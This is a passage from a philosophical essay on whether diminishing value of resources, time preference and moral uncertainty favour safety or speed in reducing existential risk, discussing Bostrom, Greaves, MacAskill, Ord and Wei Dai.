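
So if the only loss from delay is that fewer galaxies can be colonised, diminishing value strengthens the case for safety, because delay loses only the last galaxies, which add the least value, while extinction loses them all, including the first, which adds the most.

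The table uses Ord's estimate that we lose one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies each year. It assumes that 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that P is close to 1.

| Value of R galaxies | Elasticity | Delay that one percentage point of safety justifies |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 50 million years |
| √R | 0.5 | 100 million years |
| ln(1 + R) | 0.04 | 1.2 billion years |
| R/(R+1) | 0.00000000005 | about 100 billion years |

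The formula for T works only for small losses, so the last figure comes directly from the value function. On that view, waiting loses 1 per cent of the value only once the number of galaxies we can reach has fallen to 99.

The proof still holds if aliens inhabit N other galaxies. We then add value v(N + R) − v(N), which is also concave in R and is zero if we go extinct. But the proof assumes that survival is better than extinction, which may not be true if the total value of good things has a low upper limit while the total disvalue of bad things has no limit.

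### What if value is convex?

If each galaxy adds more value than the one before, E is above 1 and speed matters more than on the linear view. If value grows as R to the power k, E equals k, and one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of 50 million years divided by k. That is 25 million years if k is 2, and about 45 million if a larger civilisation gains only slightly from scale and k is 1.1.

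Moorhouse and MacAskill reject convex views on the grounds that they favour haste over survival, but a view on which value grows as R², the square of resources, doesn't. If value grows as R^k, k would have to be about 50 million for one year of delay to outweigh one percentage point of risk, and two galaxies would then be about 10^15,000,000 times as good as one.

Their objection does apply to value that grows exponentially. Suppose each further galaxy makes the whole civilisation 1 per cent more valuable. A year's delay loses about four galaxies, and so about 4 per cent of all value. A gain of one percentage point in safety would then justify a delay of only three months.

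### Diminishing across space but not across time

Parfit considered a limit on the value of quantity that applies within each period but not across time. On that view, a civilisation close to the limit in every century would lose almost nothing by having fewer galaxies, but it could still lose a great deal by starting later.

Suppose the galaxies stop being usable on a fixed date, D years from now. A year's delay then loses 1/D of the available time as well as some galaxies, so the fraction of value lost per year of delay is about 1/D + Er. If D is a billion, one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of 8.3 million years when value is linear in galaxies, and 10 million years, Bostrom's original figure, when further galaxies add nothing. Diminishing value across space makes little difference here because most of the loss comes from lost time.

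If D is much longer, it matters more. If D is ten trillion years, about the time until the last ordinary stars burn out, the corresponding delays are 50 million and 100 billion years. In both cases, diminishing value across space still favours safety.

A civilisation might also avoid the ceiling by using its galaxies in turn, moving to the second only when the first ran out of resources. Two galaxies would then support twice as many good centuries as one, so value would be linear in resources. This would require the second galaxy's resources to last until the civilisation arrived. Most of its matter would last, but the starlight it emitted in the meantime would be lost.

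### When delay also costs lives

By waiting, we lose galaxies and may also lose lives, because advanced technology might cure diseases and stop people from ageing. Diminishing value can make the future matter less compared with the people this technology would have saved if it had come sooner.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) suggests that risk aversion strengthens the case for protecting the far future, because it generally gives us more reason to prevent catastrophes. On the standard account the paper mentions, risk aversion means that value is a concave function of total welfare. But the paper compares preventing catastrophes with saving lives today, and risk aversion of this kind can favour saving lives today. People we save from malaria will have lived good lives even if humanity later goes extinct, and a concave function gives additional welfare the most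 weight when the total is small.

Suppose total welfare is equivalent to 10^10 lives if we go extinct and 10^24 if we survive, and the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. On the linear view, reducing that chance by one in a million is worth as much as saving 10^18 lives today. If value is the square root of total welfare, the same reduction is worth as much as saving about 2 × 10^13 lives today, which is still enormous but 50,000 times less.

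The second calculation makes the future matter much less than this. Suppose that all later lives together can't be worth more than B lives today, and that we reach this ceiling if we survive. There are 8.2 billion people alive, and each year of delay causes 60 million deaths that technology would have prevented. One gain in safety then balances T years of delay when

dp × (8.2 billion + B) = P × 60 million × T.

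*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, so using 60 million means assuming that technology would prevent almost all of them. Sixty million is also 0.73 per cent of a population of 8.2 billion. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (Beard and Kaczmarek) puts human mortality at about 0.8 per cent in 2021.

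| Ceiling on later lives (B) | Delay that one percentage point of safety justifies | Reduction in risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years | 7.3 percentage points |
| 10^11 | 18 years | 0.55 percentage points |
| 10^12 | 168 years | 0.06 percentage points |
| 10^14 | 17,000 years | 1 in 170,000 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 830 million years | 1 in 8 billion |

In the first two rows, safety no longer clearly outweighs speed. In both, a ten-year delay that reduced extinction risk by half a percentage point would do more harm than good.

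Someone could accept a far higher ceiling than any of these and still doubt that two galaxies are twice as good as one. Ten billion people on Earth, each living for a century, would reach a ceiling of 10^11 lives in a thousand years. The fourth row is Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted estimate", which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The last row fits MacAskill's intuition about common-sense utopia. If the first lives count in full and that utopia reaches half the ceiling, the ceiling is about 5 × 10^18 lives.

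The death tolls for the longer delays also include people not yet born. Over 168 years, 60 million deaths a year would add up to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. If only the deaths of people alive today counted against delay, a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify a delay of any length once B was above about 810 billion.

The calculation doesn't apply the ceiling to present people, and someone who thinks value is bounded may not accept this. If value is a single concave function of everyone's welfare, then once we are close to the ceiling, 60 million more deaths make almost no difference to value. The proof that E can't be above 1 then applies to lives as well as galaxies, and diminishing value favours safety again. The objection to safety therefore works only if the ceiling is very low, delay causes deaths, and there is a reason to count those lives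 in full when later ones count for so little.

On the linear view, these deaths hardly affect the result. Each year of delay loses three or four galaxies, each of which could support about 10^28 biological humans over a billion years. Adding 60 million deaths to that loss leaves the answer at 50 million years.

### Bostrom's argument for people alive today

A view on which B is zero has well-known defenders. Person-affecting utilitarians think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so they don't regard it as a loss if happy people never exist. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered what they should think about safety and speed.

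The version he discussed gives weight to future people as well as to those who exist now. But almost any large decision changes who will be conceived. Different people would exist with a delay than without one, so hardly any of them would be better or worse off because of our choice. The people our choice could affect in this way are therefore mostly those alive today, along with a few already on the way.

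Bostrom first supposed that none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take an average of 40 years of life from each of them. He thought this would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. Person-affecting utilitarians should therefore treat existential risk as very important without letting it dominate everything else, and should work on whichever problem they could do the most good on.

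This first case gives them no reason to hurry, since nobody alive today would benefit from an earlier start. But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some of us will live long enough to benefit below 1 per cent. Technological forecasts have a poor record, and a breakthrough could stop people from ageing.

Bostrom then asked how much someone would gain from access to astronomical resources. Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less money, which suggests that the gain might be small. But new technology might let people use resources to expand their minds or to live for billions of subjective years, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the benefit should level off sharply. If it doesn't, even a small chance of living that long is worth an enormous amount to each person.

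Person-affecting utilitarians therefore want humanity to survive, because extinction would end everyone's chance of such a life, but they also want the technology to arrive before people now alive have died. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while person-affecting utilitarians have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

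This is the second calculation with B set at zero. Let L be the value of the long life that each person would have if the technology arrived in time. Extinction takes L from everyone alive, and a year's delay takes L from everyone who dies that year. L appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

T = dp/(P × m),

where m is the fraction of people who die each year. Beard and Kaczmarek's 0.8 per cent gives 1.25 years for one percentage point. The answer is the same whether the long life lasts a thousand years or a billion, as long as it is worth far more than an ordinary one.

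### How much risk should people alive today accept?

Bostrom developed this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where the technology that would end ageing is superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. He likens launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The paper adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, which Bostrom says in a preface to the forum version might never get done.

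In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. A technology that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give everyone else 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the model, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. I doubt many people would approve of this, even among those who would take the gamble if everyone shared the same fate.

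The model assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He also considers a concave function, with a curvature taken from health economics, in which the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. On that function, 1,400 years are worth only 14 times as much as 40, and the acceptable risk falls to 93 per cent. Diminishing value within a life therefore also favours safety, though it makes little difference here.

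A more realistic choice is between launching now and waiting for safety work to reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and s the rate at which the risk falls. In Bostrom's basic timing model, life expectancy is highest if we launch as soon as the risk is down to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current value each year, so that s is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, we should launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, we should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50 per cent, a little over nine years. The wait is short if safety work is very fast, because the risk soon disappears, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

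I think the death rate of 1 in 40 makes delay look worse than it is. It gives the right average number of remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die in old age. The real rate is now less than a third of that. With the real rate in the formula, we should launch at a risk of about 6 per cent rather than 19. If we also gave later generations a total value of 10^11 lives, the acceptable risk would be about half a per cent.

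Individuals also differ widely from these averages. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 14 years. For someone with a 10 per cent chance, it is worth about five weeks. Bostrom infers that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

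He also describes a case in which far fewer people would die during the wait. If we expected other medical advances to reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, we could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at today's rate. Delaying a dangerous technology to make it safer leads to more deaths among people alive today only if that technology would also have saved them. We could, for example, postpone settling space for a very long time without postponing a cure for cancer.

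Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it fully, when safety work is likely to achieve most. So even with B at zero, some delay for safety is often worthwhile. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

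### Does caring more about the present favour speed?

One can give future people some weight, but less than we give ourselves. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a pure time preference, which means caring less about wellbeing the later it occurs. They argue that because we can affect the future but not the past, people in the present can now get help only from one another, while people in the future can get help from both us and their contemporaries. They don't claim that later wellbeing is worth less in itself.

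Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining disaster. Injured miners are trapped in two shafts, and a narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from the first shaft to the second but not back. A rescuer in the first shaft can help one person in either shaft. They think the rescuer should be more concerned about the miners in the first shaft, because nobody in the second can reach them. If everyone showed equal concern for all the miners, those in the second shaft would receive more care in total.

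Beard and Kaczmarek argue that a time preference mainly weakens our obligation to make the distant future slightly better, although many people assume it makes preventing extinction less important. Without a time preference, losing 0.01 per cent of wellbeing in 100,000 years' time might matter as much as losing half of all wellbeing today. A time preference means we needn't make large sacrifices now to prevent such small, distant losses, but it still matters a great deal whether there are any people in the future. Ensuring that humanity has a future becomes more important relative to maximising total future wellbeing.

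Their own principle seems to support this more directly than they say. Future people can help solve many of their own problems, but they can't prevent us from going extinct before they exist.

Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, call the absence of a time preference "near-essential" to their case for the long term, and say that even a modest one would defeat it. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Greaves and MacAskill compare protecting the future with helping people today, while Beard and Kaczmarek mostly compare two ways of helping the future.

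Neither comparison is between safety and speed. Beard and Kaczmarek present "Astronomical Waste" as an argument for reaching technological maturity as fast as possible, a conclusion Bostrom considered and rejected. They are right that a time preference makes it less urgent to reach distant galaxies, since we would settle most of them millions or billions of years from now. But a time preference also gives us a reason not to postpone a good future that could begin soon.

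Discounting each year's wellbeing by a further fraction δ adds δ to the share of value lost per year of delay, so the delay that a gain in safety justifies becomes

T = dp/(P × (Er + δ)).

Even with δ at 0.1 per cent, one percentage point of safety justifies only a 10-year delay. So a time preference can make survival matter more than the size of the future and still greatly weaken the case for safety over speed.

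Beard and Kaczmarek mention that the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the background risk of human extinction. If that risk is real and advanced technology would end it, waiting ten years exposes us to about one percentage point of extra risk. A total utilitarian should also count this risk against the delay, so concern for safety gives them a reason for speed.

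### Can a small linear part decide the matter?

Many people think that several things make the world good, and that only some of them have diminishing returns. Bostrom gave the example of diversity, since each additional person might add less of it than the last.

His conclusion still follows if a significant part of what is good adds up across people, because that linear part keeps growing after the rest has levelled off. Suppose that the value of R galaxies is

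R/(R+1) + R/1,000,000.

With one galaxy, the linear part provides about 1/500,000 of the total value. With 20 billion galaxies, the bounded part is worth 1 and the linear part is worth 20,000. The elasticity is then almost exactly 1, so one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about 50 million years, about the same as without the bounded part.

If the linear part had less weight, and provided only a tenth of the value even at 20 billion galaxies, the elasticity would be about 0.1 and the justified delay about 500 million years. If galaxies are all we lose by delaying, adding a bounded part to a linear one can never make safety less important.

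The linear part has a greater effect when people die during the delay. With a ceiling of 10^11 lives, one percentage point of safety was worth 18 years of delay. If lives beyond the ceiling still counted, but only a millionth as much as ours, the 10^17 people who could live on Earth over the next billion years would add the equivalent of another 10^11 lives, and the figure would rise to 35 years. The 10^28 people who could live in a single galaxy would add the equivalent of 10^22, and the deaths of people alive today would then have little influence on the choice. Speed can therefore compete with safety only if lives beyond some point count for almost nothing.

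People who want a ceiling to avoid reckless gambles can't accept even a small linear part, because it removes the ceiling. If we apply the same formula to stars, a 0.001 per cent chance of utopias around 10^22 stars, with extinction otherwise, is again better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, by a factor of 200 billion.

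## How should one act when unsure whether value is linear?

Someone unsure which theory is right might be 30 per cent confident that value is linear and divide the rest of their confidence among bounded, average and person-affecting views. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out that if we act only on the theory we find most likely, and it has just 10 per cent of our confidence, we may choose an option that we are 90 per cent sure is much worse than another.

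They prefer to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about anything else. This means working out how good an option is on each theory, multiplying that by one's credence (degree of confidence) in the theory, and adding up the results. The total reflects how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely the theory is.

### Why averaging needs a common scale

Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two populations.

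| Population | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

If we give the average and total views a credence of ½ each, B seems better by

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5.

But each theory's unit is arbitrary. If we multiply all the average view's values by a million, it still ranks every outcome and gamble as before, yet A is now better by about 12.5 million. Some philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that there is no fact about how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on another. If they are right, we can't average across theories.

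Greaves and Ord describe two main ways to fix a common scale. Content-based methods rely on something the theories agree on. A total utilitarian and someone who thinks only present people matter might agree about how good it is to cure a living person, and disagree only about whether future people count too. Structure-based methods use only the values each theory assigns to outcomes, regardless of what the theory is about, and rescale them to match in some respect, for example by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst outcomes.

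Content-based methods can give conflicting answers. The average and total views rank all populations of one person identically, so we could match their units there. They also rank all populations of ten billion identically, so we could match their units there instead. Raising everyone's welfare by 1 in a population of that size adds 1 to the average and ten billion to the total, so the second match makes the average view count ten billion times as much as the first does.

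### Averaging three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply these methods to three utilitarian views, with a credence of one third in each. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view.

| Outcome | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
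| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia, the happy society that never leaves the solar system, has an average value of

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533.

It is therefore about as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. The 0.0001 is only an illustration, and replacing it with 10^−22, the share of stars such a society would use, leaves the average at 0.533.

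This average may greatly understate the importance of the linear view. It gives the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, which assumes that the difference between extinction and a universe full of flourishing people matters no more on the linear view than on a view where one star's resources are enough to achieve most of the possible value. The theories themselves don't require this assumption.

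### A choice between safety and a better future

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options:

- **Safety-focused:** a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- **Upside-focused:** a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

If we treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst, their first table gives these expected values:

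| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The upside-focused option is better on the linear view, and the safety-focused one is better on both bounded views. Which is better overall depends on how we scale the views against each other. The next table shows the average of the three views on several scales. Its numbers can be compared only within a row.

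| What we make equal on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Spread of values, if the worst outcome has a probability of 1% and the others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spread of values, if all four outcomes are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
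| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise find that safety is strongly favoured on the extinction-to-best scale, on which the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. This result comes entirely from the chance of dystopia on the third view. If we replaced dystopia with extinction, the upside-focused option would have a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. It would then be worth 0.7 on all three views and would beat the safety-focused option even on this scale. So in this example the case for safety depends more on the risk of vast suffering than on the idea that further galaxies add little.

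### What did astronomers discover about ethics in the 1920s?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales because they depend on how large the affectable universe happens to be. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than people had thought.

Suppose someone in 1919 believed the Milky Way was the whole universe, and was considering a project that would let people settle a hundredth of it. If they set the value of the best feasible future at 1, the project was worth 0.01 on the linear view. Ten years later they learned that there were billions of other galaxies. With the best feasible future still set at 1, the project's value on the linear view fell to less than a billionth of what it had been, while its value on a view with a low ceiling hardly changed. The linear view would have lost nearly all its influence over the decision, even though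 the project would settle the same number of planets.

This objection seems right. If anything, learning that the universe is larger should make linear value more important, because there is more to gain.

The most promising structure-based method is variance normalisation, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls "variance voting". We choose a probability distribution over outcomes, measure how widely their values are spread on each view (the standard deviation), and scale the views so that this spread is the same. The stakes are then, in general, equally high on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this method makes the safety-focused option only slightly more attractive than their other option.

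As the table shows, the result depends on the distribution. If the worst outcome has a probability of 1 per cent, safety is narrowly better than speed, but if all four outcomes are equally likely, it is worse. The 1920s objection also applies again if we revise the distribution whenever we learn more about the universe, since a larger universe means a larger spread on the linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore use a fixed distribution, which leaves open what size of universe we should assume when choosing the distribution.

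In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that we should use the same scale for every decision. If we rescaled the theories to fit the options available each time, we could make cyclical choices. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation has a similar fault even with a fixed scale. Over a series of choices, it can lead us to do worse, according to every theory we think might be true, than if we had chosen the opposite each time.

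### Should the linear view count for more?

The pairwise method compares views by their content. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the linear view and the view on which value is bounded above but not below. On both, each further star full of suffering makes things worse by the same amount as the last, so it is natural to say that suffering is equally bad on both. They support this by imagining lower and lower ceilings on goodness. In the limit, only suffering would matter, and a utilitarian and someone who cares only about suffering plausibly agree about how bad it is.

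They then compare the two bounded views, which agree about every choice between outcomes no worse than extinction. It seems reasonable to treat the distance from extinction to the ceiling as the same on both. Together, the two comparisons put all three views on a common scale.

In the table, the worst future is worth −10,000 on the view that is bounded only above and −1 on the linear view. To make these two values equal, we multiply all the linear values by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the others, and the upside-focused option wins easily.

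The same step raises the value of common-sense utopia from 0.0001 to 1 on the linear view, close to its 0.8 on the bounded views. The three views then roughly agree about how good it is for one star to have a happy society, and disagree mainly about how much additional stars would add. This is a good reason to prefer the pairwise scale. If we instead set the best feasible future at 1 on every view, we would have to suppose that someone who becomes convinced of linear value should care far less than before about the people around the first star.

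Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, under both the best structure-based method and the best content-based method, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is greater on the linear view than on either bounded view. Linear views should therefore have more influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. They don't extend this conclusion to options that risk something worse than extinction. On the pairwise scale, a vast hell matters as much on the view that bounds value only from above as it does on the linear view.

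### When a theory with little support takes over

In one case that Greaves and Ord discuss, we can add a person whose welfare is positive but below the average. On the total view, the gain is the same however many people already exist, while on the average view the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows. On any scale for comparing the two views that doesn't change with population size, the gain therefore outweighs the loss once the population is large enough. The combined ranking follows the total view when the population is large and is more likely to follow the average view when it is small, which is the reverse of what Hurka's variable-value theory was meant to achieve.

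They prove similar results for extinction and for settling space. As the number of possible future people grows, the value of their existence grows without limit on the total view, while on the rival theories they consider, any reason to let those people not exist stays below some fixed amount. (If we also think that some critical-level theory might be right, a critical-level theory takes over instead. Credences of 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical level of 10 have the same effect as a credence of 50 per cent in a critical level of 2.)

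These results concern limits, so Greaves and Ord check whether realistic numbers are large enough. They compare the total view with a view on which only present people matter, and assume that a benefit to a present person counts equally on both. In their first example, humanity has another million years, with seven billion people per century. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives and saves 700 million in expectation, so the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the present-people view. The sacrifice is therefore justified if one's credence in the total view is at least about 1 per cent of one's credence in the present-people view.

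In the second example, people reduce their quality of life by 10 per cent for a century in order to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good, and lasts 200,000 years. The total gain is 100 million times the loss.

The choice between safety and speed depends even more on the scale. Suppose we split our credence equally between total utilitarianism and the view that only people alive today count, and we use Greaves and Ord's content-based comparison. A year's delay loses 60 million lives on both views, and on the total view it also loses about four galaxies, each with room for 10^28 people. One percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of about 50 million years, the same as if we were certain of the total view. The figure hardly changes even if our credence in the total view falls to one in a billion.

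Now suppose that we make extinction equally bad on both views instead. On the view that only present people count, a year's delay loses 0.73 per cent of everything, while on the total view it loses one part in five billion. One percentage point of safety is then worth only

0.01/(½ × 0.0073) ≈ 2.7 years.

Even with 99 per cent credence in the total view, it would be worth only 137 years. But this scale implies that saving someone alive today is more than 10^28 times as important on one view as on the other. It is hard to see why doubts about whether future people matter should depend on such a number.

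### Is it fanatical to average over theories?

Averaging over theories may itself seem fanatical if it lets a theory we think is probably false determine what we should do. Greaves and Ord accept that this is sometimes a good objection. If someone has a tiny credence in the theory that setting cats on fire is enormously good, that theory shouldn't determine their decisions. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging, Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who promises any reward we name in return for our wallet. However little we believe him, a large enough promise seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile.

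But they think decisions about extinction are more like insuring a house. People insure against fires they think have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening, and nobody considers this fanatical. The total view has serious defenders and all its rivals have major problems, so it probably deserves a credence of at least 1 per cent.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the total view is too unlikely to matter, but it doesn't help someone who adopted a ceiling on value to avoid reckless gambles. Suppose they have 99 per cent credence in a view with a low ceiling and 1 per cent in the linear view, and they think one happy star is worth about the same on both. Their 1 per cent credence in linear value then removes the ceiling and brings the reckless gambles back, just as adding a small linear part to a bounded view would.

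Greaves and Ord also concede that averaging leads to the weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion that critical-level views imply, however low our credence in total and critical-level views. They find this much more like Pascal's mugging. They suggest changing the method only for extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes, so that it still works for ordinary risks. This change would leave their examples about extinction and space largely intact, but it would need a principled threshold, which has been hard to find in earlier attempts to ignore small probabilities.

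### Tom and Eve

In 2014, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, gave an argument that linear value should have almost no influence on us. It begins with two people who don't know how much computation the universe can support. The limit is equally likely to be 10^120 operations, roughly today's best estimate, or at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of powers of three with more than seven trillion levels.

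Tom is a total utilitarian who gives almost full weight to the distant future. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast.

Eve expects to gain $450,000 and Tom expects to lose the same amount. But Tom wants money to make a good future more likely, and a good future would contain far more value in the vast universe than in the smaller one. The deal is good for him as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the vast universe.

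Dai then applies this to a single person who is unsure about ethics. Bostrom and Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, the delegates for total utilitarianism should have offered to trade their votes in small universes for more votes in vast ones. We now seem to live in a small one, so the other delegates should control our decisions, and we should stop caring much about whether distant galaxies go to waste.

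A simple example shows why both sides would agree to trade. Suppose that linear and bounded delegates each control half of our efforts, and that the universe is equally likely to be small or a thousand times larger. The linear delegates care a thousand times as much about control in the larger universe, while the bounded delegates care equally about both. If the bounded delegates get full control in the small universe and 10 per cent in the large one, their expected share of control rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If full control of the small universe is worth 1 to the linear delegates, their expected value rises from about 250 to 450.

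Dai questioned the conclusion. He still seemed to care about astronomical waste, and asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the deal. Under some versions of decision theory, we should follow the policy we would have chosen before learning the facts, even if it now works against us.

### Does anyone have to keep a deal that nobody made?

One commenter suggested that the problem lies in the moral parliament, which may not match how people do or should think. Dai replied that other methods face a similar problem. If we forbid trades, we may choose an option even though another is at least as good according to every theory we take seriously.

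Another commenter attributed the difficulty to timing. If a parliament votes on one action at a time, it will miss trades between earlier and later decisions that every delegate would welcome. It could make these trades by settling everything at the start, but it would then have to plan for every way our moral beliefs might later change.

A third commenter doubted that we could keep our side of the deal. If the universe had turned out to be vast, the deal would have required huge personal sacrifices for the distant future, and people who attempt these may burn out and achieve less. The other delegates would then have no reason to agree. The commenter also argued that no deal is necessary. A philanthropist who splits their money equally between present and future causes should give more to the future if they learn that the universe is vast, and less if they learn that it is small, simply because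 the value of the opportunities has changed.

That is right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size. On the content-based scale, even our "small" universe has room for enough people to make linear value dominate, so the philanthropist should still give nearly everything to the future after learning that the universe is small.

This also answers Dai's point about trade. If we put all theories on one scale and always choose the option with the highest average, no deal could improve the outcome on one theory without worsening it on another. We get the benefits of trade without a parliament, and linear value keeps its influence in our universe. Dai reaches a different result because his delegates start with equal votes per unit of credence in every universe, however much is at stake there. The first half of his argument holds, because delegates with such votes would gain by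 trading them. But giving them such votes is a decision about how to compare the theories, and the example of the 10^28 lives suggests that it is the wrong one.

The second half of the argument also depends on our honouring a deal we never made. Someone who would have accepted a bet yesterday, had it been offered, doesn't normally owe anything today. Even someone who thinks we should sometimes follow the policy we would have chosen in advance has to decide how far back to place that choice. If we imagine choosing before we knew any physics, the delegates for linear value would trade away their votes in every finite universe for the slightest chance of controlling an infinite one.

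A writer known as Larks accepts this last step. Larks imagines moral theories bargaining without knowing how influential a person will be or how large the world is. A theory on which each person must avoid doing wrong gives equal weight to everyone's conduct, while a theory that adds up consequences gives most weight to the conduct of powerful people. If people's impact follows a log-normal distribution, the least influential 75 per cent might account for only about 38 per cent of the total. The theories could therefore agree that ordinary people should follow moral rules and leaders should maximise welfare. By the same reasoning, theories that add up consequences would trade influence in finite worlds for influence in infinite ones. Since our world seems finite and "even kind of small", Larks concludes that these theories should now have less influence on us.

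Larks adds that a theory valuing resources exponentially could outweigh linear theories in the largest worlds. Linear value would then have little influence in either small worlds or the largest ones, which makes the method look less like a fair compromise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention Larks's argument as a possible objection to their view that linear theories should count for more. The argument is closely related to their choice of a fixed distribution for variance normalisation. If that distribution includes universes with far more resources than ours, or infinitely more, values on the linear view vary so widely that scaling them down leaves almost nothing at stake in our universe.

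### Looking for value outside our universe

In the 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject the trade, and suggests that they look instead for ways to affect universes much larger than ours. For example, our universe might be a simulation running in a richer one, and the beings who run it might let us out or respond to what we do. Our descendants could use some of their resources to investigate such possibilities and decide whether to pursue them.

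Dai isn't sure whether this is another case of Pascal's mugging. He recommends only that we become good enough at philosophy to work out the right answer, because a mistake could waste far more than the galaxies within our reach.

If total utilitarians did pursue such aims, further galaxies might have diminishing returns even for them. In a note, Forethought's *Better Futures* considers trying to produce infinite value, trading with beings who are simulating us, and cooperating with distant civilisations by predicting what they would do in return. In each case, a civilisation would try the most promising methods or partners first, so each further galaxy would raise the chance of success by less than the one before. This would strengthen the case for safety over speed if galaxies were all we lost by waiting. But the note adds that if our descendants succeeded in producing infinite value, they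 might still want to produce as much of it as possible, and the second galaxy could then matter as much as the first.
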